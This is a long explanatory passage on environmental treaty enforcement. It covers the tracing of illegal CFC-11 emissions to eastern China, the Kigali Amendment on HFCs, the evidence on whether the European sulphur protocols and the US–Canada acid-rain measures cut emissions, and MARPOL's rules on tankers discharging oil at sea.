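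To find the source, Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used two stations downwind of China, Gosan on a South Korean island and Hateruma on a Japanese one, where pollution plumes show up as spikes above the background level. They ran weather models to work out where each plume had come from and how much gas its source had released. Their study, published in *Nature* in May 2019 and described in Dialogue Earth, estimated that emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before, with most of the increase in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers could not determine which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

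*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the official scientific review for the parties, attributes about 60 per cent, plus or minus 40 points, of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. Nobody has located the source of the rest.

### What China and the other parties did

Investigators on the ground found out what the gas was used for, which air measurements could not show. In June 2018, a month after the first study, UN Environment (2018) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group in London, and the *New York Times* had traced the gas to eight Chinese factories. According to Reuters (2018), the EIA reported in July that dozens of Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make foam, and the Chinese government ordered national inspections in August. Inspectors checked 1,172 companies, closed two illegal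 plants in Liaoning and Henan provinces and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, according to Cooling Post, a trade news site. Courts or regulators also punished users. In one case, which the EIA called China's first prosecution, a company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and forfeited 1.4 million yuan in profits.

In May 2019, China's environment ministry said that its campaign had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 and that significant consumption was "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*). The amounts seized are hard to reconcile with the air measurements. Officials seized 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, by the government's count in China Daily, and a later seizure brought the total to about 114 tonnes. The extra emissions from eastern China came to some 28,000 tonnes in the four years to 2017 alone. Production must have been larger still,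 because foam traps much of the gas. The EIA estimated production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

The parties responded cautiously. In November 2018 they expressed "serious concern" and asked their scientists for a report. A year later they disagreed over whether to pursue accountability for the illegal production or focus on preventing a repeat (EIA, 2019). In the resulting *Decision XXXI/3* (Ozone Secretariat), they did not name China. They asked any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to report the circumstances, and they commissioned a study of gaps in monitoring.

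The parties have since gone further. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs. This was the first such suspension in the protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The cases differ, since China did act against its factories. But suspending North Korea did almost no economic harm to the other parties, while a ban on trade with China would have hurt many of them.

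Emissions still fell quickly. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that global CFC-11 emissions were 70,000 tonnes in 2018 and fell by 18,000 tonnes in 2019, back to their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall. The episode added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of emissions and will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

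Exposure may not explain all of this fall, because some evidence suggests that the fall started earlier. Factories that make CFC-11 also tend to release CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, and emissions of these gases from eastern China dropped in about 2016 and 2017, before the first study appeared. Some producers may therefore have stopped before they were exposed, perhaps because of local inspections. Exposure and the national campaign probably explain why the rest stopped and why, as far as anyone can tell, they have not restarted.

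### What detection depended on

CFC-11 was unusually easy to police. It has no natural source, it stays in the air for about half a century, and legal production was almost zero, so any unexplained rise was suspicious. Even so, emissions rose for five years before anyone announced it, although the increase was a quarter of the existing total. Because the estimates had an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes and shifting winds complicated them, researchers could easily have missed illegal production a tenth as large.

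A few remote stations are enough to show that someone is cheating, because CFC-11 spreads around the world. Identifying the country responsible requires stations close downwind of the factories, and Chipperfield and colleagues note that relatively few regions have them. China could not shut down the Gosan and Hateruma stations because they are in South Korea and Japan. If the same factories had opened in a region without stations nearby, scientists would have known of the breach but struggled to identify the country.

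The 2022 scientific assessment concluded that gaps in the network were too large to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. It also warned that several satellite instruments that measure ozone and related gases at different heights were due to retire within a few years, without replacements. With less monitoring, the next violation would take longer to find and be harder to attribute. The parties have adopted several decisions on monitoring since 2019, but in November 2025 they were still evaluating sites for new stations.

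A similar discrepancy has since appeared for HFC-23, a byproduct of making HCFC-22. The 2022 assessment found emissions up to eight times larger than expected from the amounts countries say they destroy. The parties asked for more measurements in 2024 and again in 2025, and KT Press reported that the discrepancy was still a concern when they met in Kigali in November 2026. The parties control HFC-23, which does not harm ozone, because they decided in 2016 that an ozone treaty could also protect the climate.

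### Why an ozone treaty controls HFCs

The protocol created the HFC problem. Companies that had to give up CFCs turned first to HCFCs, whose hydrogen lets most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFCs still contain chlorine, so the parties scheduled an end to them too, and industry moved on to HFCs, which contain none and so leave the ozone layer almost unharmed. But their carbon-fluorine bonds absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space, and over a century many HFCs warm the planet hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

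Micronesia and Mauritius, island states with much to lose from rising seas, proposed bringing HFCs under the protocol in 2009. Persuading the other governments took until 15 October 2016, when they adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda. It entered into force in January 2019 and limits each country's yearly production and consumption of HFCs, weighted by warming effect. A tonne of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so a company can cut its total by switching to a gas that warms less.

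The amendment gives three main groups of countries different dates:

| | Industrial countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Last cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet republics start slightly later than the other industrial countries. Very hot countries may postpone their freeze by four years because some substitutes work poorly in extreme heat. None had made full use of this option by the end of 2025, according to *Looking back on 2025*, a review from the International Institute of Refrigeration.

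Each country measures its cuts from a baseline, which for most developing countries is their average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of their earlier HCFC allowance. This baseline can allow a country's HFC use to grow even under a "freeze". In July 2026 Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States asked the treaty's experts to estimate funding needs from what developing countries actually consume, not from the maximum they are allowed, which suggests that some of these countries still consume less than their limits.

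The Multilateral Fund also covers HFCs, and the amendment will extend the trade ban to them from 2033. Countries have joined well ahead of that date, with ratifications rising from 169 to 176 in the year to November 2026. According to allAfrica, the 22 parties still outside include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Algeria. The ban has not taken effect, but the prospect of it may have encouraged the other countries to join, along with the Fund's money and the long timetables.

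### The United States, China and India

The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022, two years after Congress had passed its own law to phase down HFCs. American manufacturers, who had substitutes to sell, supported both. The country has left the Paris Agreement but remains in the Kigali Amendment, where its main dispute is over funding. At the July 2026 talks, it called the experts' funding scenarios "maximalist" and argued with Australia that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. About a third of that budget was left over for 2027–2029, which gives this argument some basis.

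China, the largest maker of HFCs, ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2021. Its consumption and production limits have applied since 2024, and its first cut is due in 2029. In July 2026 China pressed for a budget that matched the experts' estimate of need, but the parties settled on far less.

India also ratified in 2021 and has no limit to meet until 2028. It has an unusually large stake in the amendment. According to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), cooling already uses slightly more than a tenth of India's electricity, and demand for cooling will more than double by 2035 under current policies. Manufacturers that redesign air conditioners for a new gas can make them more efficient at the same time. The UN Environment Programme and the International Energy Agency estimate that doing both could roughly double the climate benefit of changing the gas alone.

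### Is one gas at a time the answer?

The 2022 assessment estimates that compliance with the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, a large amount for one agreement. Most of that would come after 2050. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an advocacy group that campaigns for faster cuts, puts the warming avoided by 2050 at 0.1°C. The 2100 estimate excludes HFC-23 and compares compliance with a world in which HFC use grows without controls. The amendment's own contribution is probably smaller, because some controls would have existed without it. The EU, for example, began its own phase-down in 2015.

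Barrett has long proposed splitting the climate problem into separate treaties, and Kigali is the closest thing to a test of that idea. Durwood Zaelke, the president of IGSD, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, while longer timetables and the Fund made the deal acceptable to poorer countries. The United States, China and India have all accepted binding limits under the amendment, which no treaty on carbon dioxide has achieved.

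One reason not to read much into this is that HFCs were easy to control. They account for only about 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and a small number of chemical companies make them. Several of those companies already held patents on the replacements and stood to gain from a ban, as DuPont had with CFCs. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every power station, vehicle and steelworks, and most of its largest producers have no substitute to sell. Kigali also took over a fund, expert panels and a trade ban that governments had trusted for a quarter of a century. It therefore shows that governments can add another gas to a working treaty, but it doesn't show that they could start a new treaty for each gas.

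It is also early to call the amendment a success, except in how many countries have joined. Most developing countries have so far had to meet only a freeze, and India's group has not yet had to do even that. The UN credits the Fund's HFC projects with helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about a thousandth of the 80 billion tonnes that supporters expect the amendment to avoid by 2050.

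Nitrous oxide fits the protocol better than HFCs do, because it damages ozone as well as warming the climate. But controlling it would be harder, since it would mean regulating farmers rather than a few chemical companies. At the July 2026 talks, Lesotho proposed only that the expert panels study it, but withdrew the proposal by the end of the week, saying it might try again at a later meeting.

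## Acid rain treaties in Europe and North America

In 1979, eight years before the Montreal Protocol, 32 countries in Europe and North America signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. Members have since added eight protocols, three of which limit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. None of these treaties bans trade with non-members or pays poorer members for their cuts. But some of each country's sulphur falls within its own borders, so each government had some reason to cut emissions even if others did not. Emissions fell much further than the first sulphur protocol required, and economists still disagree about whether the protocol caused any of the fall.

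### From the chimney to the lake

Burning coal and heavy fuel oil releases the sulphur in them as sulphur dioxide. Some of the gas settles near the chimney within hours. The rest can stay in the air for up to a week, and the wind may carry it a thousand kilometres or more. On the way it reacts with oxygen and water to form sulphuric acid, which comes down in rain, snow and fog. Nitrogen oxides (not nitrous oxide, the farm gas that damages ozone) form nitric acid in a similar way. In the 1950s and 1960s power companies built taller chimneys to clean the air in nearby towns, and this sent more of their sulphur abroad.

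The harm acid rain does depends on the ground it falls on. Limestone neutralises the acid. The granite and thin soils of southern Norway and Sweden neutralise little of it, so it washes out calcium and magnesium, which trees need. It then dissolves aluminium, which runs into lakes and damages the gills of fish. In the 1960s scientists began to link Scandinavia's acid lakes to sulphur from other countries. According to *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018), several governments doubted the link until new studies confirmed it between 1972 and 1977.

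### Whose sulphur falls where

A European monitoring programme, EMEP, calculates how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country. Governments report their emissions, and the programme places them on a map divided into squares, originally 150 kilometres across. A computer model uses weather records to follow the sulphur from each square and calculate how much rains out or settles along the way. Measuring stations across Europe provide a check on the results. The programme then adds up the squares to produce a table with a column for each emitting country and a row for each receiving country.

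*A Tale of Two Collectives* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1994) uses the table for 1985. Belgium emitted 226,000 tonnes of sulphur that year. About 149,000 tonnes fell on the 26 countries in the study, and the rest fell in the sea or left the region. Belgium received 42,800 tonnes, West Germany 24,700, France 23,800 and Denmark 1,100. The share of Belgium's sulphur that falls on each country hardly changes from year to year, so it can be used for forecasts. If Belgium cuts its emissions by 1,000 tonnes, it will receive about 189 tonnes less, West Germany 109 less and Denmark 5 less.

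Adding up the rows and columns for other countries shows who stood to gain from a treaty. The figures below are for 1985, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur.

| | Emitted | Share falling at home | Sent to the other 25 countries | Received from the other 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 50 | 23% | 8 | 94 |
| Sweden | 146 | 29% | 34 | 176 |
| West Germany | 1,198 | 30% | 439 | 415 |
| Poland | 2,150 | 31% | 753 | 516 |
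| Britain | 1,862 | 26% | 367 | 71 |

Norway received about twelve times as much sulphur as it sent abroad. Closing every chimney in the country would have removed only about a tenth of the sulphur that fell on it. Britain sent abroad five times as much as it received, and 87 per cent of the sulphur that fell on Britain came from its own emissions. Norway and Sweden campaigned for a treaty, while Britain resisted one for years. West Germany, which sent and received similar amounts, first opposed a treaty and later supported one.

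Even Britain had a reason to cut its sulphur emissions. Suppose that a tonne of sulphur does £1,000 of damage wherever it lands in the 26 countries. For each tonne that Britain cuts, 0.256 tonnes less falls on Britain and 0.197 tonnes less on the others. A British government that counts only British damage will pay up to £256 to cut a tonne. The 26 countries together would want it to pay up to £453, so even without a treaty Britain is willing to pay more than half of that amount. In the ten-country example, a country receives only a tenth of the benefit of its own cut.

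Nitrogen oxides travel further than sulphur. Only 2.7 per cent of Britain's nitrogen oxide emissions fell on Britain, and none of the 26 countries had more than 11 per cent of its emissions fall within its own borders. Sources of nitrogen oxides are also harder to control. In 1980 vehicles produced 54 per cent of nitrogen oxides, while power stations and industry produced about 85 per cent of sulphur emissions. A government could regulate a few dozen power stations, many of which it owned at the time, more easily than millions of drivers.

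Murdoch and Sandler then tested which countries had cut their sulphur emissions most between 1980 and 1985. Richer countries and those with more political freedom cut more. Countries that had more of their own sulphur land within their borders seem to have cut more too, though this result is weaker. Countries also free-rode, cutting their own emissions by about 780 tonnes less for every 1,000-tonne fall in the sulphur arriving from abroad. These estimates are rough because they cover only 26 countries, but they fit the idea that governments were mostly weighing their own costs and benefits.

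### Thirty per cent for everyone

The first agreement required very little. The environment was one of the few subjects the Soviet bloc and the West could easily discuss, and UNECE (2019), the UN's economic commission for Europe, traces the convention partly to a 1975 conference on security and cooperation between the two sides. Sweden and Norway wanted limits on sulphur, but Britain and West Germany refused, so the convention that the 32 countries signed in Geneva in November 1979 contained no targets or timetables. According to Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, its vagueness also helped, because it brought the reluctant countries into shared research and monitoring. A 1984 protocol gave EMEP a regular income by charging each party a set percentage of the programme's costs.

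In March 1984, Sweden and a group of like-minded states met in Ottawa and declared that they would each cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The declaration was not legally binding, but this "30% Club" put pressure on governments that had not joined. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 made the target law, requiring each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993.

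Countries could meet the target by cutting either their sulphur emissions or the amount of sulphur crossing their borders, an option included for the Soviet Union. The wind over Europe blows mostly from the west, so most Soviet sulphur stayed in the Soviet Union or went east. Moscow could meet the target by cleaning up or moving plants near its western border. Twenty-one countries signed. Britain, the United States, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Romania and Turkey did not. The European Community could not join because too few of its members supported the protocol.

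A flat percentage cut is easy to negotiate and check, but it does not account for how much each country has already cut or where its sulphur lands. Britain objected that its emissions had been falling since 1970 and that the 1980 baseline gave it no credit. Other countries had met the target before they signed. By Murdoch and Sandler's figures, ten of the 26 countries had cut emissions by 30 per cent or more by 1985, including France by 56 per cent and Austria by 51 per cent, and eight of those ten signed. Britain had cut by 24 per cent, almost as much as West Germany, which signed. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that for many participants the treaty was modelled on cuts they had already made.

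### West Germany, then Britain

West Germany changed its position in 1982. At a conference in Stockholm that June, scientists advised that lakes in sensitive areas would turn acid unless they received less than 3 to 5 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year. According to *Looking back over 40 years*, a history by the Swedish-based campaign group AirClim, West Germany then surprised the other environment ministers by urging every country to tackle pollution at its source.

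The main reason was domestic. In 1981 German foresters and newspapers began to report that the country's forests were dying, and the Green Party, which campaigned on the issue, entered the federal parliament in March 1983. That year the government ordered large power stations to fit scrubbers, which spray limestone slurry through the exhaust gas to remove the sulphur. West German sulphur emissions were 25 per cent below the 1980 level in 1985 and 71 per cent below it in 1990. The scrubbers were already running by the time fears that the forests would disappear proved exaggerated.

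German power companies now bore a cost that their foreign competitors did not, so the government wanted the European Community to impose similar rules on all its members, much as DuPont wanted international limits once it expected American ones. The Community adopted the Large Combustion Plants Directive in 1988, after five years of argument. The directive set a separate target for each member state's existing power stations. West Germany and France had to cut sulphur from these plants by 70 per cent by 2003, and Britain by 60 per cent. Britain had refused to join the Helsinki Protocol, but the directive put it under a binding limit.

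British policy had begun to shift two years earlier. The state-owned electricity board had long argued that the science did not justify the cost of scrubbers. In 1986, after joint research with Norway and Sweden, it accepted that British sulphur was harming Scandinavian lakes and agreed to fit some scrubbers. Most of the later cut in emissions came from switching to a cheaper fuel, natural gas. After the government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, the new companies built gas-fired power stations, which emitted almost no sulphur and cost less than fitting scrubbers to old coal plants. When negotiators met in Oslo in 1994, Britain could promise deep cuts because it expected to burn much less coal.

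### Critical loads

The Oslo Protocol of 1994 replaced the flat percentage cut with targets based on critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution a place can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. It might be 3 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year for a lake on granite and many times more for fields on chalk. Scientists mapped critical loads across Europe and compared them with EMEP's estimates of how much sulphur was falling.

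On many sites, closing the gap would have cost more than governments would accept. Negotiators therefore left out the most sensitive 5 per cent of ecosystems in each grid square and aimed to close 60 per cent of the remaining gap. For example, if a square could bear 5 kilograms per hectare and received 15, the gap was 10, and the aim was to cut the amount received by 6 kilograms, to 9.

Computer models then calculated the cheapest way to do this. The best known, RAINS, combined the critical loads and EMEP's table with estimates of what cuts would cost in each country. Suppose one country can cut a tonne of sulphur for $300 and 30 per cent of its sulphur falls on sensitive lakes, while another can cut a tonne for $200 but only 5 per cent falls there. Keeping one tonne off the lakes costs $1,000 in the first country and $4,000 in the second, so the first should cut more, even though it pays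 more for each tonne it cuts. Requiring every country to cut by the same percentage would ignore this difference.

Negotiators started from the models' results, and governments then bargained the targets down, citing costs. The resulting Oslo Protocol set a separate limit for each country. Germany had to cut emissions by 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35 per cent. Britain had to cut by 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010. Britain, Spain, Greece and Ireland, which had all refused the flat 30 per cent cut, ratified the protocol.

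The Oslo limits may not have required much that governments weren't already planning. Isaksen cites a study by the economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta, who used a numerical model to calculate what cuts each country would choose for itself, given the others' cuts. The Oslo targets were very close to these choices. Setting a different limit for each country can attract more countries because each gets a target that suits it, but for the same reason the limits may add little to what the countries would have done alone.

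The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 applied the same method to four pollutants at once: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia from farming, and volatile organic compounds, which are vapours from fuels and solvents. Some of them cause several kinds of harm, so treating them together lets a country make the cheapest cuts first. Governments again agreed to smaller cuts than those recommended on the basis of the models, and the European Commission did not sign because it was dissatisfied with the result. The EU set its own stricter emission ceilings for member states in 2001 and joined the protocol in 2003.

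In 2012 the parties revised the protocol, setting targets for 2020 and, as IISD notes, the first binding limits on fine particles in any treaty. These particles lodge in the lungs. The revision did not take effect until October 2019, less than three months before the target year began. AirClim considered the limits clearly too weak to bring pollution below critical loads. The parties' own review reached a similar conclusion in 2022, and in December 2023 they agreed to revise the protocol again. Any new limits will also need enough countries to ratify them before they take effect. Several countries of eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia have never joined the protocols, and Byrne counts their absence among the system's main weaknesses.

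### Did the sulphur protocols cut sulphur?

By 1993, the 21 parties to the Helsinki Protocol had together cut their emissions by more than half, far beyond the promised 30 per cent. The cause of the cut is disputed. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994, accounting for the fact that countries chose whether to join. They found that countries that ratified the protocol cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

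In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) used data on 30 countries going back to 1960 to compare the change in members' emissions after the protocols with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced members' emissions by about 3 per cent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 per cent. Over the eight years from 1986 to 1993, 3 per cent a year adds up to more than a fifth.

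To test whether chance could produce such results, they drew 1,000 random sets of imaginary members and estimated each imaginary treaty's effect. Results as large as the real ones were rare when imaginary members could join and leave from year to year. When they stayed in for the whole period, as real members do, such results were common enough that the researchers could not rule out chance, and they wrote that no definitive conclusion was possible. In the journal article that followed, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) let each country's emissions follow their own curved trend and found no significant effect of either protocol.

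Isaksen reached a very different answer with synthetic controls. She used emissions estimates from 1970 onwards for countries around the world. For each of twelve countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol, she built a comparison mix of countries that had not. Her treaty period starts in 1980, just after the Geneva Convention. Ten years later, the twelve countries' emissions were 22 per cent below those of their comparison mixes. By 1993, the twelve countries' emissions had fallen by 49 per cent and those of the mixes by 27 per cent. On this estimate, the treaty caused a large part of the cut, though less than half. The published version, Isaksen (2020), keeps the conclusion that the protocols cut emissions well beyond what would have happened anyway.

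The result held up in most of her checks. All ten variations of her method showed a reduction. When she removed the countries that had signed the Geneva Convention but not the Helsinki Protocol, whose emissions the talks may also have lowered, the average effect over the whole period rose from 18 to 28 per cent. No single country's result is statistically significant, but the combined result for all twelve is. The evidence is somewhat weaker if emissions in neighbouring countries tend to rise and fall together, as they probably do. When she moved the start of the treaty period from 1980 to 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect became small and insignificant.

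#### Start dates and trends

The choice of start date can change a treaty's estimated effect. Suppose a member's emissions fall by 4 per cent a year from 1980 and an outsider's by 2 per cent. A researcher who dates the treaty from 1986 finds the same two-point gap before and after, treats it as the member's own trend, and concludes that the treaty did nothing. A researcher who dates the treaty from 1980 attributes the whole gap to it, and estimates that by 1990 the treaty has left the member's emissions 19 per cent lower than they would have been at the outsider's pace. Ringquist and Kostadinova's data start in 1980, so every year they could count as "before" came after the Geneva Convention.

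Correcting for trends has a similar result. In much of western Europe, sulphur emissions rose in the 1960s, peaked in the 1970s and then fell. A curved trend for each country can follow most of that path, so if a treaty made the fall steeper, the trend absorbs much of the treaty's effect. Isaksen applied Aakvik and Tjøtta's approach to her own data and found that adding even a straight-line trend for each country eliminated the estimated effect. But without any correction, the estimated effect includes cuts by countries that joined because their emissions were already falling.

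Isaksen defends the 1980 start by arguing that governments anticipate treaties. The Geneva Convention was mainly about sulphur, and a government that expected 1980 to become the baseline had reason to cut early. But few governments are likely to have expected this in 1980, when Britain and West Germany had just blocked all targets and the 30% Club was four years away. Nearly all of the effect Isaksen finds appears in the first five years, when emissions were already 23 per cent below the mixes', so most of the cuts came before anyone had signed the Helsinki Protocol. If a treaty caused them, it was the Geneva Convention, which contained no targets, or the talks around it.

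#### Other causes

The price of oil more than doubled from 1979, which could also account for early cuts, because western European countries burned less heavy fuel oil, which is high in sulphur. France is the clearest case. It had ordered a large fleet of nuclear reactors after the first oil shock of 1973, and their share of its electricity rose from about a quarter in 1980 to about two-thirds in 1985. French sulphur emissions fell by 934,000 tonnes in those five years, more than any other country's, for reasons that had little to do with acid rain.

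A synthetic control can remove the effect of France's switch to nuclear power only if the comparison countries were making the same switch. Isaksen's mixes relied most on the United States, Iceland, New Zealand and Britain, none of which built reactors on the French scale in those years. When choosing the mixes, she gave each country's dependence on fossil fuels a weight of only 0.5 per cent and past emissions a weight of 90 per cent. Matching France's emissions in the 1970s could not account for the reactors that were about to open.

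The effects of EU law are harder to separate from those of the treaty. Byrne reports that the Community adopted some of its air pollution laws partly to carry out the convention, so the treaty may be partly responsible for their effects. These laws also bound Britain and Spain, which were outside the Helsinki Protocol, and so narrowed the gap between the protocol's members and outsiders. But the main directive dates from 1988, so it cannot explain a gap that had opened by 1985. It probably did more to keep emissions falling in the 1990s, when the Commission could take a lagging member state to court and the convention's parties had no comparable power.

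Industry in the east collapsed with communism. East Germany, a member of the Helsinki Protocol, emitted about 12 per cent more sulphur in 1990 than in 1980. Bulgaria, also a member, had barely cut its emissions by 1990, but two years later they were down by 19 per cent because its factories were closing. The total for the 21 parties in 1993 therefore includes large cuts caused by an economic depression. Isaksen avoided this problem by excluding Germany, the former Soviet republics and most of the former eastern bloc. Her estimate is cleaner as a result, but it leaves out some of the largest polluters in the treaty.

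The evidence suggests that the 30 per cent obligation did little. Ratifiers did not cut noticeably faster after 1987 than countries that had been on the same path. The wider process probably did more, though less than the full 22 per cent. EMEP's table made it hard for governments to deny where their sulphur went, and the convention brought the subject to their ministers every year. West Germany and Britain both changed policy after research into the damage, though West Germany worried mainly about its own forests.

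The protocols on other pollutants are a partial check on this view. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required parties to bring nitrogen oxides back to their 1987 level by 1994. On average the countries in Isaksen's sample did so, while emissions in their mixes rose by 20 per cent. Twelve countries also made a non-binding pledge at the same time to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 per cent by 1998, and nine of them missed it. Isaksen found that emissions of volatile organic compounds fell by 37.5 per cent by 1999 under the 1991 protocol, against 20.5 per cent in the mixes.

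The oil shock is less likely to have distorted these estimates, because their treaty periods start in 1987 and 1990. But cars are a main source of both kinds of pollution, and from 1993 the EU required catalytic converters in all new cars. Isaksen attributes that law partly to the Sofia Protocol, which encouraged such measures, but acknowledges that it may equally have come from the EU's own efforts to agree on car standards.

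### The United States and Canada

The United States did not join the Helsinki Protocol, although Canada did. About half of the acid falling on eastern Canada came from American sources, mainly coal-fired power stations in the Ohio valley. In 1982 the American government rejected a Canadian proposal that each country halve its emissions. It changed its position only in 1990, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act after President George H. W. Bush had promised action on acid rain.

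The law capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of the 1980 amount, and left companies to decide who would make the cuts. Each year the government issues a fixed number of allowances, most of them free, and a power station must hand in one for every ton it emits. It can buy allowances, sell them or save them for later. Suppose one power station can cut a ton for $100 and another only for $400. If the first makes the cut and sells its spare allowance to the second for $200, both are better off and total emissions don't change. Instruments in the chimneys measure emissions continuously, and a power station without enough allowances pays an automatic fine, set at $2,000 a ton in 1990.

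The US market in sulfur dioxide allowances opened in 1995 for the dirtiest power plants and in 2000 for nearly all the others. The plants' emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, although tighter rules on other pollutants caused part of the later drop. The programme cost between one and two billion dollars a year, roughly a quarter of what the EPA had first predicted. Allowances that forecasters had expected to cost several hundred dollars sold for about $70 in 1996.

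Trading was only one reason the cost was low. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, and freight rates fell enough for power stations in the Midwest to afford low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Many plants would have switched to it without the law, so some of the cuts, like some of Europe's, would have happened anyway.

In March 1991, four months after Bush signed the law, the two countries concluded the US–Canada Air Quality Agreement. The United States promised to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level and to cap power station emissions permanently at 8.95 million tons, both of which US law already required. Canada promised to cut emissions in its seven eastern provinces to 2.3 million tonnes by 1994, a target it had set itself in 1985, and to cap national emissions at 3.2 million tonnes from 2000.

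Neither government therefore had to do much beyond what it had already decided to do. The agreement added a duty to warn the other country about large new sources of pollution near the border, a joint committee and regular public reports on progress. It also meant that a later Congress could not loosen the cap without breaking a promise to Canada. In 2000 the two countries added limits on the pollutants that form ground-level ozone, and the American commitments again rested largely on rules the EPA had already issued.

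## Oil and carbon dioxide from ships

A government can order a power station on its own soil to fit a scrubber, but a ship spends most of its working life on the high seas, where only its flag state, the country that registered it, has general authority over it. Owners may register their ships where they like, and many choose Panama or Liberia, which earn registration fees and have little reason to pursue polluters off distant coasts. Governments therefore write common rules for ships through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states. The IMO's rules on oil changed how shipyards build tankers. Its plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gases has twice stalled close to adoption.

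### Why tankers dumped oil

An empty tanker rides too high to sail safely, so after a delivery the crew filled some cargo tanks with sea water as ballast. They also washed out other tanks. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next loading port. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts this oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average voyage. The world's tankers discharged a million tonnes or more a year this way, twice as much as accidents spilled. The oil killed seabirds and fouled beaches, though scientists disagreed about lasting harm to other marine life.

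Governments first tried to limit how much oil captains discharged. A 1954 convention restricted dumping near coasts, and governments later tightened its limits and included them in the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL). Within 50 miles of land, a captain could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit was 60 litres of oil per mile. A tanker could discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage, which for the average tanker meant under 7 tons instead of 400.

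If captains had obeyed these limits, tankers would have released almost no oil. Obeying was also cheap, because crews could let the oily water settle, pump out the water from below and load the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. According to Mitchell, this saved about $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. But independent tanker owners carried other people's oil, so they had less reason to save it.

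Enforcement was the weak point. Crews of patrol aircraft could spot a slick near the coast but often couldn't tell which ship had left it. They also couldn't measure whether a ship was exceeding the limit of 60 litres per mile, and only the flag state could prosecute a breach of that limit. The limit for the whole voyage was easy to check, because a tanker that arrived at a loading port with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But the loading ports belonged to oil-exporting states, which had little to gain from prosecuting the ships that carried their oil. Surveys by oil companies in the 1970s found that tankers were discharging several times the legal amount on average, and those of independent owners far more.

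### Building the rule into the ship

MARPOL, which governments signed in 1973 and revised in 1978 before it took effect, added rules about tankers' equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only sea water, so ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil from the cargo, which dissolve the residue so that the crew can pump it ashore. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

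Most shipping states objected to segregated tanks, which added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage and brought the owner no benefit. The United States pushed for them. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how the United States took over leadership from Britain, which had cared less and had less power over other countries. The U.S. Coast Guard drew up plans to require segregated tanks on large new foreign tankers that carried oil to or from American ports. At the IMO, the United States also proposed double hulls, which cost even more, and other governments accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid double hulls.

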